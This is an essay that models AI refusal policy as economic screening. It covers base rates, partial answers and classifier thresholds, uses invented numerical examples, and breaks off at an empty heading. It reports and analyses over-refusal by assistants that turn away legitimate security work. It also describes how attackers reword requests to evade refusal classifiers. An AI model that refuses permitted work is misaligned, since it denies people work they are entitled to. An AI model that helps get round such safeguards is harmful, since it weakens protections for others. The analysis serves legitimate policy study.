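# Refusal Policies as Screening: How AI Assistants Respond When They Cannot Tell Benign Users from Malicious Ones

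## The problem: users the assistant cannot tell apart

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests. The companies that run these assistants, called providers, each set a refusal policy, which is a set of rules for which requests get a full answer, a limited one or none. These policies are hard to write because harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "Find vulnerabilities in my code." A developer may type this to patch a program, and an attacker who has obtained the same program may type the same words to break in.

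The provider can see the request, the rest of the conversation and perhaps the account's history, but not who owns the code or what the person will do with a list of its flaws. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's published rules for model behaviour, acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, what the user intends or how the answer will later be used.

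Requests like this are *dual-use*: the answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusal policy from the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a question about exploiting heap overflows (a way of corrupting a program's memory), which could come from a security researcher or from a well-resourced hacking group in the middle of a campaign. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is an ordinary immunology question, but it could also be a step towards altering a virus so that the immune system misses it. Wybitul argues that the harm depends on who is asking and why, so the content alone is not enough to judge whether such a request is harmful.

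### Types, errors and base rates

Economists call a hidden characteristic of this kind a *type*. Here, a user's type is either benign or malicious, and it is defined separately for each request. Someone who asks for a cake recipe and then for help breaking into an employer's payroll system is benign for the first request and malicious for the second. The *base rate* is the share of malicious users among those who send a given request.

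A provider that cannot tell benign users from malicious ones will sometimes refuse a benign user (over-refusal) and sometimes help a malicious one (under-refusal). Irregular holds that any policy will produce some of both, and that providers should explicitly weigh one against the other.

Security professionals complained a good deal about over-refusal in the summer of 2026. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues that restrictive models hamper security teams during live incidents, and that the attackers they face work without such limits. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes filters that stop researchers even when the software's owner has given permission for the test. In that report, Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security consultancy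 NCC Group, explains that a suspected flaw may turn out to be unreachable in practice, and that a researcher can hardly confirm it is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Defenders therefore need the same working attack that attackers want. These reports come from people whose work is hampered by refusals, and they are better evidence that over-refusal happens than of how often it does.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, point to GTG-1002, an attack Anthropic documented in 2025, in which many requests that each contributed little added up to a serious offensive capability. They also observe that the value of helping defenders builds up in small amounts across a wide population, while a small fraction of attacks accounts for most of the damage. Counting mistakes is therefore a poor way to judge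 a policy, since one under-refusal may do more harm than several hundred over-refusals.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response across all of them. Claude's decisions are then "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic writes that some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use the result to do harm. Other tasks would be fine even if most of the people asking had bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. The right policy therefore depends on the possible harm and benefit as well as the share of malicious users.

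### Screening and signalling

A party that lacks information about people can sometimes get it by designing the choices they face. This is called *screening*, and insurance is the textbook case. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies insurers that cannot tell which customers are more prone to accidents. Asking would help little, because everyone would claim to be low-risk. But the insurers can offer two contracts, one with full cover at a high price and one with partial cover at a low price. High-risk customers choose full cover because they expect to need it, while low-risk customers choose the cheaper contract, so the insurers can infer each customer's risk from the choice.

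An *incentive constraint* determines how partial the cheap cover has to be: each type must do at least as well with the contract meant for it as with the contract meant for the other type. As an invented example, suppose that every customer owns 100 and an accident destroys all of it. The chance of an accident is one half for high-risk customers and one fifth for low-risk ones, insurers price each contract to break even, and a customer's satisfaction is the square root of income. High-risk customers then insure themselves in full for 50. Low-risk customers would like to insure in full for 20, but high-risk customers would buy that contract too. Insurers can therefore sell only about 24 of cover at the low-risk rate, for a premium of 4.80, before high-risk customers switch to it.

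So careful customers bear most of their losses themselves, only because careless customers exist. Rothschild and Stiglitz stressed how wasteful this is, since the careless customers end up no better off than they would be in a market of their own. A defender who is refused because attackers type the same words is harmed in much the same way.

*Signalling* reverses the order of moves, so the informed side goes first, with a claim or a costly act meant to show its type. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as the example. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* in money and effort, and the more productive ones *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

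- The less productive workers stay away if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means that *y\** is above 1.
- The more productive workers get the education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means that *y\** is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, although education in this example teaches them nothing that an employer values. The sorting works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence also showed that perfect sorting can leave every worker worse off. If the groups are equal in size and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, the more productive workers net less than 1.5 after paying for their education, and the less productive earn 1.

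Both examples end in an equilibrium, a stable outcome in which nobody gains by acting differently if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. In a *separating equilibrium* the types behave differently, so behaviour reveals type. In a *pooling equilibrium* they behave alike, and the uninformed side learns nothing. In a partly separating equilibrium, behaviour is evidence of type but does not always reveal it. If all of an assistant's benign users mention their job, and some but not all of the malicious ones do too, then mentioning a job is weak evidence of good faith. *Deception by Design* (2015), on network defence, relates separating, pooling and partly separating equilibria to truthful, deceptive and partly truthful behaviour.

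The outcome depends on the details of the market. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, pooling cannot last because a rival insurer can always attract the low-risk customers with slightly different terms. Separation can also fail when high-risk customers are few, because sharing a contract with them then costs the others little and a rival can profit by offering one contract to everyone. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later let firms and customers choose what to disclose about their contracts, and found that there is always a stable outcome, in which both types buy a common contract and the high-risk type adds a supplement. These results rely on competition among insurers, so they do not apply directly to a single provider deciding how its assistant should respond.

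### Why refusal is mostly screening

The provider moves first, setting its refusal policy before users make requests. Linder and colleagues describe how a company usually writes a detailed policy, then trains its models to follow it using examples derived from the policy. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported for Bloomberg that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training and has released the text publicly. OpenAI also publishes its Model Spec. Benign and malicious users then choose how to respond to the rules. They can ask plainly, reword the request, offer a reason or go elsewhere.

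The commitment is looser than in the textbook model, though. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind its written rules and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with them. People in the security industry told InternetUA that the same request might get a detailed answer one day, a trimmed version another day and a refusal on a third. Users therefore respond both to the written policy and to what they learn about the actual policy by trying requests, and persistent users learn more.

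A bare refusal policy also lacks the menu that made screening work for the insurers, whose two contracts separated customers by how much cover they wanted. The defender and the attacker want the same list of flaws, so to separate them a provider has to find some option that benign users will take and malicious users will not. Irregular describes responses between allowing and refusing, such as allowing a request while monitoring the user or after some verification. An access tier with conditions attached could separate the two groups, and so could anything that makes a *jailbreak* (an attempt to obtain an answer that the rules would withhold) take more effort than the answer is worth.

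Users send a signal when they explain themselves, for example by saying they are penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic notes that Claude typically cannot verify such statements, although they can still make a benign or malicious reading more likely. Wybitul points out that adversaries can easily fabricate anything that appears only in the chat. Still, when Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different opening lines, all three refused one and carried out the other. Typing a sentence is no harder for an attacker than for a defender, so the cost difference that Spence's signal depends on is missing.

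### How little formal work there is

Few researchers have modelled refusal as a game between a provider and users whose intentions are hidden. Linder and colleagues say that public discussion of principled refusal policy is limited. They propose five dimensions on which experts can rate a request, such as how much of an attack the answer would complete and how often legitimate users make such a request. Their framework helps a provider write a policy but does not model how users would react to it.

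The most similar formal models come from network security. Pawlick et al. (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, describe a game in which the sender of a message is either benign or malicious and the receiver sees only the message. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) proves that one such game has no separating equilibrium, because the sender wants to deceive the receiver whatever the sender's type. A benign user of an AI assistant wants the provider to recognise them as benign, so the proof does not directly apply, though imitation by malicious users may lead to a similar result.

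*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) has the same order of moves as the refusal problem. An AI company commits to a policy, and then a defender and an attacker act under the conditions it creates. However, that policy covers the release of a new model, not which requests the model answers after release.

### A running example

Because there is no established model, the arithmetic from here on uses an invented example. In it, 1,000 people send the same dual-use request; 990 are benign and 10 are malicious, a 1% base rate of malicious users. The provider has three possible responses.

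| Response | Benefit per benign user | Harm per malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 300 |
| Partial answer | 0.4 | 15 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A *partial answer* keeps much of the benefit and leaves out the most harmful detail. For the request about vulnerabilities, it might describe the weak points in the code and how to repair them without supplying a working attack. OpenAI calls its version *safe completion*. In the example, a partial answer keeps 40% of a full answer's benefit and 5% of its harm.

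The provider wants to maximize total benefit minus total harm, both measured on the same arbitrary scale. Benefit and harm include only what the assistant adds beyond what the best other source provides. A malicious user's gain beyond that source is called *uplift*.

Each malicious user privately gains 10 from a full answer, much less than the 300 of harm, which falls on other people. The provider can use the harm to measure how bad a mistake is. It can use the private gain to predict how an attacker will behave, since someone who stands to gain 10 will not spend 11 to get the answer, however much damage the answer would do.

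The table's zero for a refusal assumes that a refused user is no worse off than before. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested something close to this on the public chat logs of 15 deployed models. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev measured the effect of a refusal by comparing what users did next. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance that the user came back by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no clear effect. Returning to a chatbot is not the same as benefiting from it, but a refusal evidently harms some users, or the provider, beyond withholding the answer.

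Intent also comes in degrees, though the figures of 990 and 10 divide users into only two groups. Some hobbyists probe systems without permission and report what they find, and others report it only for a fee. Both fall between the employee who patches a company's software and the criminal who breaks into it. Intent can change, too. A previously unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to InternetUA, and a researcher who began looking in good faith may change their mind after finding one. Anthropic allows for shifts within a single conversation, so if a user says they want to whittle a knife to kill a relative, Claude may stay wary for the rest of the exchange even if the user then says it was a joke.

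Some users ask before they have decided what they will do. Even a cleverer rule could not reveal their intent, because they have not formed one yet. For these users, the base rate is better read as the chance that an answer will end in harm. A menu that relies on people choosing according to their type cannot sort them.

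## One response for everyone who sends the same request

The simplest refusal policy gives the same response to everyone who sends the same request. The provider doesn't learn which users are malicious, but it can still choose a good response if it has some idea of what share of them are malicious and how much good or harm an answer does.

### Answering or refusing

Suppose that the provider can only answer in full or refuse. Let *p* be the base rate, *b* the benefit of an answer to each benign user and *h* the harm from each malicious one. The average request then brings (1 − *p*)*b* of benefit and *ph* of harm, so answering is at least as good as refusing when

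(1 − *p*)*b* ≥ *ph*, which means that *p* ≤ *b* / (*b* + *h*).

With the running example's benefit of 1 and harm of 300, the limit is 1/301, or about 0.33%. The provider should answer if three of the 1,000 senders are malicious and refuse if four are. Ten are malicious in the example, so answering everyone in full nets 990 − 3,000 = −2,010. Refusing everyone nets zero, but the 990 benign senders get no answer.

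Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters here, so the provider has to judge how many useful answers would make up for one misuse. It does not have to value an answer in money or lives.

### Adding a partial answer

A partial answer gives each benign user 0.4 and lets each malicious user do 15 of harm. At a 1% base rate it nets 396 − 150 = +246, which beats both the full answer and the refusal. Two comparisons show when this holds:

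- A full answer beats a partial one if the extra 0.6 for each benign user outweighs the extra 285 of harm from each malicious one. That requires 0.6(1 − *p*) ≥ 285*p*, so *p* can be at most 0.6/285.6, or about 0.21%.
- A partial answer beats a refusal if 0.4(1 − *p*) ≥ 15*p*, so *p* can be at most 0.4/15.4, or about 2.6%.

The provider should therefore answer in full when up to 2 of the 1,000 senders are malicious, answer in part when 3 to 25 are, and refuse when 26 or more are. A provider that could only answer in full or refuse would refuse in most of the middle range. With three malicious senders, it would instead answer in full, for a net gain of 97, while a partial answer would net about 354.

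A partial answer is the best response at some base rate whenever it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. The two shares are far apart in the example but may be much closer for some requests. If a security researcher has to reproduce a flaw to know whether it is dangerous, as Anley of NCC Group argues, an answer without the working attack may be of little use. A partial answer that kept only a tenth of the benefit would net 99 − 150 = −51 at the 1% base rate, so the provider would do better to refuse.

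### Severity and the base rate

Both cut-offs fall as the possible harm rises. The table shows the cut-offs when the benefits stay the same and all the harms are multiplied or divided by ten.

| Harm from a full answer, per malicious user | Full answer best below | Refusal best above | Best response at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.1% | 21% | Full answer |
| 300 | 0.21% | 2.6% | Partial answer |
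| 3,000 | 0.021% | 0.27% | Refusal |

The same 990 benign and 10 malicious users should thus get three different responses, depending on what the malicious ones could do with the answer. If safeguards run by the provider or someone else stop half of all misuse after the assistant answers, the expected harm halves and both cut-offs roughly double. Anthropic writes that Claude need not act as the last line of defence, because the company and the businesses that build on Claude can have their own safeguards.

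The cut-offs don't depend on the base rate, but a change in the base rate can move a request across them. At the middle row's level of harm, the assistant should answer fully if one sender in 1,000 is malicious and refuse if 50 are. The base rate can differ even between two requests on the same subject. Anthropic compares a question about which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas with a demand for detailed, step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home. Most people who ask the question are probably curious or worried about safety, and Anthropic thinks Claude should probably tell them what not to mix. It wants Claude to be more hesitant about the demand for instructions, because a larger share of the people who send it are probably malicious, and the instructions would be more harmful and less useful to everyone else.

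The right response also depends on the setting. Anthropic allows a retailer of firearm-cleaning equipment to have Claude explain in detail how solvent trap kits work, which Claude does not do by default. These kits catch cleaning fluid, but people can convert them into silencers. The retailer's customers presumably differ from the general public, so the same question can call for a different response. "The same request" must therefore mean the same words in the same context, including everything else the assistant can see.

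### Why both kinds of error remain

If everyone gets the same response, the provider can remove one kind of error only by accepting the other. Refusing produces 990 over-refusals and no under-refusals, while a full answer produces no over-refusals and 10 under-refusals. With a partial answer, each benign user misses 0.6 of benefit, 594 in all, and the malicious users still do 150 of harm.

Refusing at random does not help either. If the provider refuses a share *q* of these identical requests, it commits 990*q* over-refusals and 10(1 − *q*) under-refusals. Each under-refusal avoided therefore adds 99 over-refusals, whatever *q* is, so a mixture can at best match the best single response. In practice random refusal is probably worse, because users can ask again. If each attempt has an even chance of refusal, a user who tries five times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one answer.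 The day-to-day inconsistency that security researchers described to InternetUA could let users get answers this way.

A more capable model may write better partial answers, or notice a detail in the conversation that a weaker model would miss, but it still cannot tell apart two users whose messages and context are identical.

If the provider knew each user's type, it would answer the 990 benign users in full and refuse the other 10, for a net gain of 990. The best single response nets 246. The difference of 744 is the most that any method of sorting users could add in this example, before subtracting any losses the method causes. A method that annoys or excludes many benign users could easily cancel that gain.

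### How Anthropic and OpenAI write the rule

Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 senders resembles the calculation above, although Anthropic assigns no numbers to harm and benefit. If Claude can only answer or refuse, the formula shows what Anthropic's two extreme cases imply. Declining a task that even one user in a million could misuse is right only if a single misuse does about a million times as much harm as an answer does good to one benign user. Carrying out a task even when most of those asking mean ill is right only if a misuse does less harm than an answer does good to one benign user.

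Anthropic also lists factors that Claude should weigh, and several correspond to terms in the formula. The probability of harm, given the plausible reasons behind a request, depends on the base rate. The harm's severity, its reversibility and the number of people affected are all part of *h*. How much Claude's help adds beyond freely available information corresponds to uplift.

Anthropic also considers factors that a calculation of benefits and harms would leave out. It gives less weight to harm that Claude causes through another person's choices or because someone deceived it. It also writes that providing instructions for dangerous gases without hesitation would not fit Claude's character, even if the user could find them elsewhere. A provider that only added up benefits and harms would have no reason to say this. Anthropic is partly describing what kind of agent it wants Claude to be,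 so its constitution should not be read as a pure cost-benefit rule.

Considering everyone who might send the same request also affects how Claude should refuse. When information is almost always harmless but occasionally dangerous, Anthropic suggests that Claude can decline without judgement and acknowledge that this user is probably not malicious. Anthropic adds that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

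OpenAI relies more on rules about content. Its current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context when judging people's intentions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged the two "philosophically and practically similar". The previous year's rules are therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's general approach, though individual provisions may have changed.

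The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous and no other rule forbade an answer. Models were never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. When asked for dual-use information, they were to give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could increase the risk. The rule therefore prescribed a partial answer, regardless of what share of the people asking were malicious.

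For instance, a shopkeeper who asked about common shoplifting methods was supposed to get a list of them without details of how to carry them out. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief could use the same list, but considered it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused. It preferred to treat such cases as misuse by a person, which could lead to action against the account.

Users who stated a harmful purpose lost the benefit of the doubt. In OpenAI's example, the model was to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre for someone who simply asked for it, but refuse someone who wanted help building the bomb and asked for the same number. The refusal can hardly prevent much harm, since anyone can look up the formula for a sphere's volume. OpenAI's stated reason was that helping would implicitly endorse the illicit plan. The rule screens out only malicious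 users who say what they are planning.

OpenAI did consider imitation in at least one example, in which a 41-year-old father asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The model was supposed to offer general arguments and avoid persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the ban on targeted persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The father may be sincere, but he gets a response chosen for everyone who might send his message.

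In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that any decision rule has to work even if users largely know what it is, because people find out how to get the answer they want and word gets around. The formula treats the base rate as given, but the policy itself can change it. Suppose that 999 benign users and one malicious user send a request, and the provider correctly answers in full for a net gain of 699. If word of this attracts three more malicious users, the same answer nets 999 − 1,200 = −201. A provider should therefore use the base rate it expects once people know the policy, which may be higher than the one it sees today.

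### Do partial answers work?

OpenAI has trained its models to give partial answers since GPT-5. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which it published in August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, working on a school project or building explosives. Safe-completion training teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, and focuses on whether the output is safe. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training, especially in dual-use domains. In September 2025, it changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to safe completion, and said in its *Model Release Notes* that it expected responses to become more helpful and transparent.

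The improvement in safety could arise because a model trained on refusals still answers some malicious requests in full, even though a partial answer gives a malicious user more than a refusal does. In the running example, suppose that such a model answers a share *f* of the dual-use requests in full and refuses the rest, without telling the two types of user apart. Its answers then bring 990*f* of benefit and 3,000*f* of harm, while partial answers to everyone bring 396 and 150. Partial answers are therefore safer if *f* is above 5% and more helpful if *f* is below 40%, so they are both safer and more helpful between those values.

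A model that already refused nearly all such requests would become less safe if it switched to partial answers, and one that already answered most of them would become less helpful. OpenAI's result is therefore plausible for requests that models with the older training handled inconsistently, but it does not imply that partial answers are safer than reliable refusals.

OpenAI itself kept plain refusals for some cases. In its 2025 Model Spec, a request to multiply a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen gets only a short refusal. When a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb, the model declines to give instructions but offers to discuss how engineers plan remote activation in safe fields such as robotics.

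*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how users feel about partial answers, with 480 people recruited online. The researchers wrote neutral-looking questions and paired each with a benign and a malicious motivation. For example, a request for classic jokes could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to turn the jokes against a particular group. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate the pairs and kept those whose motivation at least five of six human annotators read as intended. Participants saw 20 of the questions, covering offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy.

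Each participant used four chatbots and asked each one two questions, one with a benign motivation and one with a malicious one. The chatbot answered one question fully and responded to the other with a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic or "partial compliance" (general information without actionable detail). Participants rated every response on seven-point scales for measures such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again, producing 3,840 evaluations.

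Participants liked full answers best, and the motivation they had been assigned made almost no difference to their ratings. Among the alternatives, they preferred partial compliance, which cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Ratings depended most on how well the response matched the participant's expectations.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine leading language models rarely gave partial answers of this kind. Six reward models, which score responses during training, undervalued these answers. The researchers conclude that providers should focus more on writing better refusals and less on detecting intent.

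The experiment supports part of that conclusion. It suggests that partial answers spare benign users much frustration, which matters if refusals drive some of them away, as Kireyev's data on returning users indicate. But the researchers measured how people felt about the responses, not what anyone could do with them. The malicious participants were also ordinary people playing a role, and a real attacker might be much less satisfied with an answer that left out the one detail they needed.

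Both groups preferred a full answer in the ratings. If that preference carries over to real users, offering them a free choice between full and partial answers would not reveal which group a user belongs to.

Zheng and colleagues' version of partial compliance is also a problem because it is deliberately vague or incomplete, contains no explicit refusal and creates an illusion of compliance. Some participants may have been satisfied because they did not notice that anything was missing. Mowshowitz endorses a rule in Anthropic's constitution that forbids this. If Claude helps only in part, it should make clear where it is holding back, although it need not explain why.

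Whether the assistant says it has withheld something affects how much a partial answer is worth to a benign user, which the running example sets at 0.4. A developer who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere, but one who thinks the list of weaknesses is complete may release unsafe software. In that case, the partial answer could be worth less than a refusal. An open partial answer would probably earn lower ratings than a disguised one, but the experiment did not separate the two, so the size of the gap is unclear.

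### When the harm could be catastrophic

The pooled rule requires the base rate and the harm, and the provider knows neither for the most dangerous requests. This is a serious objection to deciding such cases by expected value, because it is hard to find average estimates that anyone has reason to trust. With a trustworthy average, the provider could apply the rule despite not knowing the exact base rate, since net benefit is linear in that rate. For example, if the provider thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, it should act as if the rate were 1%.

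Suppose one misuse would do a million times as much harm as one benign use does good. A full answer is then better than a refusal only if fewer than about one sender in a million is malicious. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the provider would have to learn the true intentions of about three million randomly chosen senders and find that all of them were benign. But it cannot learn senders' intentions, which is why it gives them all the same response.

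The harm is just as hard to estimate. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 malicious users would each cause 300 units of harm, as in the running example, but the remaining one would cause a disaster worth 10 million. The average harm per malicious user rises from 300 to about 10,300, and the highest share of malicious users at which answering in full is better than refusing falls from 0.33% to about 0.01%. Nearly all of the change comes from an event the provider may never have observed. Two careful analysts could differ tenfold on its likelihood and reach opposite conclusions about the same request.

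Partial answers help when the uncertainty is moderate. In the running example, they are the best response when between 0.21% and 2.6% of senders are malicious. A provider whose estimate is near the middle of that range can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and still choose correctly. Partial answers help less with catastrophic requests, where even 5% of the harm may be intolerable.

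AI developers usually respond with fixed prohibitions. Anthropic has hard constraints that no instruction can change, such as refusing to help create biological weapons. In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI describes hard rules that users and developers cannot override, mostly prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. It says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it thinks they are necessary for the broad range of people who will use its models. OpenAI also values specific rules because they make responses to similar prompts more consistent when the assistant lacks the information to judge each case well.

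A provider can prohibit an answer without estimating the base rate if it decides that the possible harm is so large that no believable rate would justify answering. The pooled rule gives the same result in these extreme cases, because its cut-off for refusal is lower than any base rate the provider could hope to establish. A prohibition also has an advantage over a calculation. Because it makes no exceptions, a user cannot change the result by arguing that the base rate is lower than the assistant thinks or that the benefit is larger. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, for example, ruled out a precise recipe for methamphetamine regardless of context but allowed a general account of the drug and its dangers.

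A prohibition leads to over-refusal because a legitimate researcher gets the same refusal as everyone else, however valuable the work might be. The benefits of a request, like the harms, can be extreme, and one of the people turned away might have been developing a vaccine. The assistant doesn't weigh that possibility in individual cases, so the provider has to consider it when deciding what to prohibit.

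It is hard to decide which requests a ban on helping to create biological weapons should cover. In OpenAI's examples, the model confirms that Ebola is on the US government's list of regulated pathogens but refuses to explain how to multiply a small sample of a dangerous one. Wybitul's question about which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognise falls somewhere between the two. The ban does not settle whether to answer it, so the provider still has to judge who is likely to ask.

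## Sorting users by the content of their requests

A provider can do better than giving every user the same response if benign and malicious users tend to write different messages. From here on, the 1,000 users in the running example still want the same list of a program's weaknesses, but their messages differ. Many will paste in their own test results, and a few may ask how to keep the scan out of the server's logs. A *classifier* is a model that scores requests on such differences, so the provider can refuse some and answer the others.

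### From a flag to the odds of malice

A simple classifier either flags a request or lets it through. Its *detection rate* is the share of malicious users it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of benign users it flags. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the base rate:

odds of malice after a flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If the classifier detects 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, the ratio is 18. With a 1% base rate, a flag raises the odds of malice from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, a 15% chance. For an unflagged request, the ratio is 10% to 95%, and the chance of malice falls to about 0.11%.

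On average, this classifier flags 9 of the 10 malicious users and 49.5 of the 990 benign ones. About 85% of the 58.5 flagged users are benign, because benign users far outnumber malicious ones. The provider should still refuse everyone flagged, because about 15% of them are malicious, far above the 2.6% cut-off for refusal. It can give full answers to the remaining 940.5 benign users and one malicious user, which nets 940.5 − 300 = 640.5. That is 394.5 more than the best single response, which netted 246, and a little over half of the 744 that perfect knowledge would add.

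A provider using the same classifier should respond differently when the base rate of malicious users changes. If 10% of a group were malicious, even an unflagged member would have a 1.2% chance of being malicious, and the provider should give unflagged members partial answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar policy. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

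Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a request is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more malicious users but also more benign ones. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The table uses an invented curve that has a 90% detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate. It assumes that benign and malicious users' scores follow bell curves of the same width and that the provider refuses everyone flagged.

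| Benign users flagged | Malicious users flagged | Best response to the rest | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | Partial answer | 351 |
| 5% | 90% | Full answer | 640.5 |
| 14% | 97% | Full answer | 754 |
| 30% | 99% | Full answer | 669 |

The best single threshold on this curve flags about 14% of benign users. That is a lot of over-refusal, but each malicious user who gets a full answer causes 300 in harm. Any given benign user is three times as likely as any given malicious one to send a request that scores exactly at this threshold. The provider nets more, about 786, if it uses two thresholds, so that it answers low-scoring requests in full, answers middle-scoring ones in part and refuses high-scoring ones.

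### When malicious users adapt

These figures assume that people write the same messages whether or not a classifier reads them. If malicious users learn which phrases trigger it, detection might fall from 90% to 50% while the false-positive rate stays at 5%. Five malicious users would then go unflagged, and full answers to all unflagged users would net 940.5 − 1,500 = −559.5. The best response to this group would then be a partial answer, which nets 376.2 − 75, or about +301.

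The benign users have not changed their behavior, but about 940 of them now get a worse answer because of what ten people did. Each loses 0.6 units of benefit, for a total of about 564. The classifier still does slightly better than giving everyone a partial answer, which would net 246.

Giving unflagged users full answers is better than giving them partial ones only when the detection rate is above about 80%. Between 69% and 80%, full answers still do more good than harm, but partial answers do better. Below 69%, full answers are worse than refusing everyone.

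The provider cannot measure the detection rate from its logs, because a successfully disguised request looks like an ordinary one. If it believes the rate is 90% when it is actually 50%, it will keep giving full answers at a heavy loss. A provider unsure which of these rates is correct should give full answers only if it is at least 76% confident that the rate is 90%.

*Strategic classification* is the study of how people change the features a classifier measures. In the model that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, the decision-maker first announces a rule, and people then decide whether a better result is worth the effort or expense of changing their features. Screening follows the same order. The decision-maker aims to pick a rule that still works after people have responded to it.

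Suppose the classifier gives each request a score out of 100 and the provider refuses anything above 50. Rewording a request takes 0.4 units of effort for each point it removes from the score. A full answer is worth 10 units to a malicious user, who will therefore remove up to 25 points to get one. Malicious users whose original requests would have scored between 50 and 75 now get through. If the provider instead refuses everything above 25, malicious users succeed only if their original requests would have scored 50 or below, as the provider first intended.

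The lower threshold also affects benign users who score between 25 and 50. They could reword their requests too, but an answer is worth only 1 to each of them, which justifies removing at most 2.5 points, so most of them lose the answer. If rewording took effort worth only 0.1 a point, a malicious user would be willing to remove all 100 points, and no threshold would work.

Anthropic described this trade-off when explaining a mistake in launching its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said it had first hidden the safeguards from users because people can probe visible ones, and that hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic apologised for hiding them and warned that keeping the visible ones robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

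Honest users may also change their behaviour in ways that make things worse. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) build on the 2016 model in *LLM Detection as an Intervention* to study tools that detect AI-written text. In their model, each user decides how much of a task to hand to an AI and how much to edit the result, and is penalised if one measured attribute exceeds a threshold. They prove that a detector can lead some people to use AI more, because once they are editing out the telltale features, the rest of the AI's work becomes more attractive. A detector can also lower the quality of what people produce, even when the attribute it penalises is itself a flaw.

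Their theorems do not cover refusals, but refusals could cause a similar distortion. A security researcher who learns that the word "exploit" triggers a filter may leave it out and get a vaguer answer. This may also make benign requests harder to tell from disguised malicious ones.

### Measured error rates

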